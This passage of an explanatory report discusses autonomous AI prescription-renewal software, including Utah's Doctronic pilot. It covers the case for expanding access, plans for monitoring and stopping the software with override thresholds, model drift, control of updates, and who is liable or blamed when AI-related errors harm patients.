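Mello's other concern is scope creep. Once a system is in use, its vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it received at the start. Utah shows signs of pressure to expand. Doctronic hopes to add drugs it first left out for safety, including injections for diabetes. The state went from renewals to first-time prescriptions within nine months, and its presentation to the board asked for help with about 40 more proposals. However, each new company needs its own agreement, and the reviews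 have become more thorough since the first.

Changes to an existing product are harder to control. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians thought it overcautious. Suppose the tuned software approved 50 of the 87 requests per 1,000 that physicians thought it had escalated needlessly, but also 10 that it had been right to escalate. More patients would get their drugs quickly, and the overall agreement rate would rise from 85% to 89%, but the software would be more dangerous for those 10 patients. The old agreement rate would describe a version no longer in use, so the state should restart the count, at least for the kinds of request that the change affects.

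### Access and missed medication

The case for the pilots is that people go without drugs they need. The memorandum cites an estimate that missed medication is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable costs. All but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal, and 22.1% of the state's adults have no primary care provider. New patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. The shortage may get worse. An Intermountain Health executive quoted in KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035.

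Renewal software could address only part of this harm. People also miss doses because they forget, dislike the side effects or can't afford the drug. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription, including cost. When a prescription runs out, Utah pharmacists can also dispense an emergency refill of many drugs, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. The state said in its early update that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

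The access argument also supports the service as a whole more than it supports removing its physicians. A patient in a rural county can already request a renewal at midnight in the first phase, and waiting until the next morning for a physician's approval does her little harm if she still has pills left. Ending that approval helps mainly if there are too few physicians to do the reviews. At five minutes each, 50,000 renewals a year would take about 4,200 hours, the work of two to three physicians. At the rates seen in the first five months, those physicians would question about 4,500 of the renewals, and a second physician would agree with them in about 1,500 cases. Utah could reasonably use the physicians' time elsewhere if nearly all of these turned out to be requests for a routine blood test. But if even 1% of the 1,500 would have caused a serious injury, the reviews would prevent 15 such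 injuries a year.

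## Monitoring, stopping and answering for harm

Once clinicians stop approving each case, a hospital has to find a system's errors by monitoring it. It should write its monitoring plan before launch, because much of the evidence about a product arrives only after hospitals start using it. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025, of which only three had been evaluated for outcomes such as death or readmission. Faults can also appear early. According to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 60 of 950 authorised AI devices were associated with 182 recall events, about 43% of them within a year of authorisation.

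*Clinical Domain*, a guide for leaders of academic medical centres, recommends deciding in advance how far performance may fall before the hospital acts, and what it will do then. The hospital might recalibrate the model, suspend it, refer the problem to the vendor or retire the product. A hospital that sets its limits after launch may not know what was normal before, and managers who depend on the software have a reason to excuse poor results. The contract may also give the hospital no right to see logs, refuse an update or return to an older version.

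### How performance decays

A model can get worse without anyone changing it. The usual reason is distribution shift, a difference between the data the model was built on and the data it now receives. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists changes in patients, clinical practice, devices, coding systems and the computer systems that supply data as causes. For example, if a hospital opens a dialysis unit, its renewal software will start receiving requests from patients with a kind of kidney disease it has rarely handled.

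The Epic Sepsis Model went through such a shift when COVID-19 arrived in 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reported that daily alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020.

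The patients who remained in hospital were sicker, so some of the extra alerts may have been right, and the count doesn't measure how much accuracy fell. It was still a useful warning, because a hospital can count alerts the same day but can't measure accuracy until it learns which patients had sepsis.

A model can also appear to become less accurate because staff use it to prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose it flags 200 patients, 50 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, giving a positive predictive value (PPV) of 25%. Staff treat the flagged patients and prevent 20 of the 50 deteriorations. The records now show only 30 correct flags, a PPV of 15%. They also list the 20 patients as not having deteriorated, so if the developer retrains the model on them, it will give similar patients lower scores, and staff may stop treating those patients.

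This problem is worst for an autonomous system that treats everyone it flags, because no flagged patients go untreated for comparison. The hospital could hide the output for a small random group of patients, but only if it is unclear whether acting on the output helps. Otherwise, the hospital can ask clinicians to judge a sample of charts as they stood before any flag, without telling them which patients the model flagged.

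### A monitoring plan

Hospitals have no agreed set of monitoring limits to adopt. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, describe the evidence on specific monitoring methods as sparse and heterogeneous. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* leaves which measures should trigger action to future research. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* suggests tracking calibration, overrides, false positives and patient outcomes, among other measures. It also warns that a system can stay accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital or patient group.

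A plan for the renewal software in the earlier examples, which receives 200 requests a day, might look like this. In the plan, "stop" means that every decision goes back to a clinician.

| What the hospital measures | When, and who reads it | Review if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for which all required data arrived | Weekly, a named engineer | Below 99% | The software renews a drug with a required result missing |
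| Overrides in a random 200 renewals | Weekly, the lead pharmacist | 17 or more, or 4 or fewer | 20 or more |
| Escalated requests | Weekly, the clinic manager | More than 30 a day | Patients run out of pills before anyone answers |
| Renewals that a second pharmacist judges unsafe | Weekly, a named doctor | Any | One causes serious harm, or two have the same cause |
| Errors in each patient group | Monthly, the safety committee | Above the range found in local validation | The committee can't explain the rise within a week |
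| Deaths and admissions within 30 days of a renewal | Monthly, the safety committee | Above the rate before launch | The software probably contributed to a death |

A computer should also check the data feed every day, since a broken feed can cause harm before the weekly meeting. Any doctor or pharmacist on duty should be able to stop the software, even though a mistaken stop delays some renewals. Only the named doctor and engineer should be able to restart it, because restarting it by mistake can repeat the original error.

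The weekly figures leave out harm that patients suffer at home or report to another department. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) advises hospitals to define what counts as an AI-related safety event, add AI categories to their incident reports and give frontline staff a way to flag worrying outputs. Without AI categories, a hospital may record ten overdoses from the same software as unrelated medication errors. AHRQ also recommends comparing live performance with the vendor's figures and the hospital's first validation.

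The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published similar guidance in September 2025. The voluntary guidance has seven elements, including continuing quality monitoring, risk and bias assessment, and confidential reporting of safety events. CHAI had already announced a plan for hospitals to report a model's local results to a shared registry, using the same measures, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*. Pooled results would help most with rare harms, which one hospital might see only once.

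### How many overrides should prompt a review

The limits of 17 and 20 overrides come from a simple calculation. Suppose reviewers normally override 5% of renewals. In a sample of 200, the expected number and its standard deviation (the typical variation due to chance) are:

Expected overrides = 200 × 0.05 = 10

Standard deviation = √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) = about 3.1

Two standard deviations above 10 is 16.2, so 17 overrides prompt a review. Three standard deviations above 10 is 19.2, so 20 overrides stop the software. The table shows how often a week's sample would reach each limit.

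| True override rate | Chance of 17 or more | Chance of 20 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, as normal | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| 7.5% | 33% | 12% |
| 10% | 79% | 53% |

If nothing has changed, the limit of 17 will prompt about one needless review a year, and the limit of 20 will stop the software about once in seven years. If the override rate doubles, it will probably prompt a review within a week. A rise to 7.5% is harder to detect, but the chance of at least one review over four weeks is about 80%. A hospital that must detect such a rise sooner needs a larger sample.

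Very few overrides are also a warning. If the true rate is still 5%, the chance of seeing 4 or fewer in a week is under 3%, so reviewing every such week would add about one more needless review a year. A count that low may mean the software has improved or the reviewers have stopped reading. Approval times can help show which explanation is right. According to *Clinical Domain*, a clinician who signs off an AI-drafted note in under a minute is almost certainly not reviewing it.

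The hospital has to take its normal override rate from its own first stage of review. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* found override rates of 12% to 38% in the four studies that reported them. At 12%, a hospital would expect 24 overrides in 200, so a limit of 20 would stop a normally working system most weeks.

Greater autonomy makes this check slower. When reviewers read all 200 renewals a day, they complete a full sample of 200 daily. If they read only 5%, as Utah's rules for Doctronic eventually permit, the same sample takes 20 days, during which the software handles 4,000 requests. The plan above avoids this delay by sampling 200 renewals a week, or one in seven, which takes about 17 hours of pharmacist time if each review lasts five minutes.

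### Care while the system is off

A hospital can stop a system safely only if someone else can do the work. A clinic that has cut its staff to one pharmacist can't review all 200 requests a day by hand, but it could sort them by urgency. If 40 patients have less than three days' supply left, the pharmacist can review their requests in under three and a half hours and then start on the others. To get through the rest, the clinic needs an agreement with another clinic or a list of staff it can call in.

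Staff should practise working without the AI, because clinicians who rarely do a task unaided may have lost some of their skill at it. Turning the software off for a morning twice a year would give them that practice and show whether the phone numbers in the plan still work.

The hospital then has to find the patients the error has already affected. Suppose an update made the software treat missing kidney results as normal, and staff discovered this 14 days later, after the software had handled 2,800 requests. If the log records the software version and the data behind each decision, the hospital can search for renewals with a missing kidney result and perhaps call 84 patients instead of 2,800.

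*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes a hospital system that kept such a log. Staff had written 752 reusable instructions for a language model and used them 15,322 times, though only two instructions had completed central review for use across the organisation. The log recorded each response, its citations and any feedback, so the hospital could identify users affected by a defect and retest instructions after the model changed. The study followed the system for only 29 days after it opened to all staff, and searching records carries less risk than prescribing, but an autonomous system needs a log at least as complete.

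### Controlling updates

Most AI medical devices don't learn from new patients while in use. Farhad Abtahi of Sweden's Karolinska Institute explains in Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία* that they are "locked" after approval, so each improvement requires retraining and validation. Abtahi and colleagues developed AEGIS, a framework for deciding whether to release a new version. The outcome can be approval, conditional approval, referral for clinical review, or rejection. A separate alarm indicates when the version already in use needs attention, which is sensible because rejecting a bad update doesn't show that the old version is still safe.

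In the United States, a predetermined change control plan lets UpDoc make certain changes without a new submission. Patients get routine improvements sooner as a result, but the tests that each change must pass may not include the hospital's patients, record system or chosen threshold.

A more accurate version can still be worse for some patients. Suppose the old version gets 40 of 1,000 stored cases wrong and the new one gets 30 wrong. The new version might have corrected 30 of the old errors and introduced 20 new ones. If 15 of those 20 are in patients with kidney disease, the hospital should not use it for them. Running both versions on the same cases reveals this quickly, because clinicians need to read only the 50 cases that only one version got right.

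How much testing to repeat depends on the change. New wording on a screen may need only a check that patients understand it. A changed threshold needs a rerun on recent local cases, while a new underlying model needs local validation, a silent run and a return to review before each decision. If a product is built on another company's language model, that company may alter or retire the model, so the contract should require notice of any change and let the hospital stay on a fixed version while it tests the next one.

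The hospital should also rehearse rolling back to the old version. A rollback can fail if the record system's data format has changed since the hospital last used that version.

The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, describes a proposal for lighter monitoring, limited to devices that are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients. Developers would periodically retest these devices on existing test data, and registries would look for bad trends across health systems. Retesting on old data is cheap and can detect changes in the software but not in the patients, so the proposal depends on the registries for the latter.

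### What hospitals do in practice

Many hospitals test less than this. In a 2023 national survey, 61% of US hospitals that used predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias (Nong et al., 2025, *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*). Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) found little comprehensive piloting or monitoring of imaging AI in 2022.

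Testing before launch may have become more common. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* reports on interviews with 27 US healthcare leaders in May and June 2026. Of those whose organisations had deployed outside AI products, 92% said they had evaluated them. But only 44% of the leaders had a dedicated place for testing, and they disagreed about what validation meant. For some it meant checking that a workflow ran properly, which could miss wrong diagnoses.

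Monitoring after launch seems rarer. Black Book Research's *New Healthcare AI "Operational Control-Plane" Benchmark Finds Governance Readiness Lagging* (2026) reports that 75% of those surveyed did no routine monitoring of drift or performance and 84% did not record overrides consistently. These figures come from a press release by a market-research firm and an AI consultancy, so they are weak evidence. If they are roughly right, most hospitals could not use the override limits above because they lack the override counts.

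*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 deployment studies. Nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians' oversight after launch. Yesil's conclusion that monitoring was entirely absent goes too far, because a hospital may have monitored a system without describing it in a paper about the launch. Still, other hospitals can't learn from those papers how to monitor their own systems.

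*Clinical AI Beyond Development* found 18 relevant studies, only some of which monitored systems in live use, and concluded that hospitals acted on monitoring more readily when they had linked it to a procedure for correcting faults. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a working arrangement that combines experiments, clinicians' feedback, technical monitoring and cost tracking. It shows that continuous monitoring is feasible, at least for one hospital's tool for clinicians.

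### Who answers for harm

When an error injures a patient, the clinician is generally liable if their care fell below the professional standard. The hospital may be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own failures in choosing or supervising equipment, and the developer may be liable for a defective product. Under the American Medical Association's October framework, as Kallur summarises it, accountability should depend on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The table applies these criteria to a patient injured by a wrong renewal.

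| What went wrong | Who should mainly answer |
|---|---|
| An update made the software treat missing results as normal | The developer, and the hospital if it skipped its own tests |
| A doctor put a drug that needs blood tests on the permitted list | That doctor, and the hospital if nobody checked the list |
| Overrides reached 25 in a week and the software kept running | The hospital |
| A reviewer approved a renewal despite a dangerous result on the screen | The reviewer, and the hospital if it allowed 30 seconds per case |

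At A3, the last row no longer applies, because nobody reviewed the case. More of the responsibility should then fall on the developer and the hospital, which chose to remove the reviewer. This can make the patient's case harder to prove. The patient may have to show that the software was defective or that the hospital supervised it badly, rather than that a doctor ignored a test result, and the records needed as proof belong to the developer and the hospital.

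In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases where nobody has clearly assigned or carried out such responsibilities, even though the law still applies. Agyei proposes assigning them for each stage of a system's life and setting up ways to investigate incidents, inform patients and offer redress. A contract between hospital and developer can help by settling who pays, but the injured patient isn't a party to it.

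Keeping a clinician in the process solves the problem only if the clinician can do what the hospital expects. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) discusses the work of Price, a legal scholar who points out that rushed clinicians have little time for careful oversight. He proposes giving them clear, limited roles, with training and support. A pharmacist might then be responsible for checking the kidney result and the list of other drugs, but not for faults inside the model that no pharmacist could see.

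EU law assigns some of these duties directly. According to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), the AI Act requires hospitals using high-risk systems to follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the systems, monitor their operation and report serious incidents immediately. Hospitals must also keep automatic logs for at least six months. For medical devices, these duties have been delayed until August 2028. Six months is too short for some uses, since a cancer that software missed may take two years to appear. Hospitals should keep logs for at least as long as an error can go unnoticed.

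The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured patient who sues the manufacturer must show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The AMA's principle could give hospitals a reason not to monitor, because a hospital that finds a fault must answer for ignoring it. But the principle also bases responsibility on the ability to prevent harm, which a hospital has whether or not it monitors. Regulators and courts should therefore treat a failure to monitor at least as seriously as a slow response to a warning.

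### Public blame after AI-related harm

Patients may blame the hospital when AI is involved in harm, whatever the law says. Choi, Kim and colleagues tested this in two studies, published as *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (*npj Digital Public Health*, 2026). According to the University of Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science, people were more likely to hold the hospital responsible, complain and consider legal action when AI was involved in the harm than when only a human physician was. The reaction was weaker when the physician seemed to be working actively with the AI rather than just relying on it.

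Other research suggests that blame depends on how much the clinician did. *From Assistance to Autonomy* cites surveys in which the public mostly held physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often blamed developers and institutions. It also cites experiments in which mock jurors did not judge clinicians more harshly for following AI advice that met the standard of care. In *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging*, a British survey, 110 of 146 respondents (75%) agreed that the hospital should be responsible for inaccurate results when no human supervised the AI.

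These findings give hospitals good reason to be careful with autonomous systems, but also a reason to keep a physician visibly involved even if the physician doesn't catch errors. A doctor who confirms each renewal on a video call might reduce complaints while approving the same wrong prescriptions. A hospital that cites public reaction as a reason to keep its reviewers should still test whether they catch known errors, and tell patients what they check.
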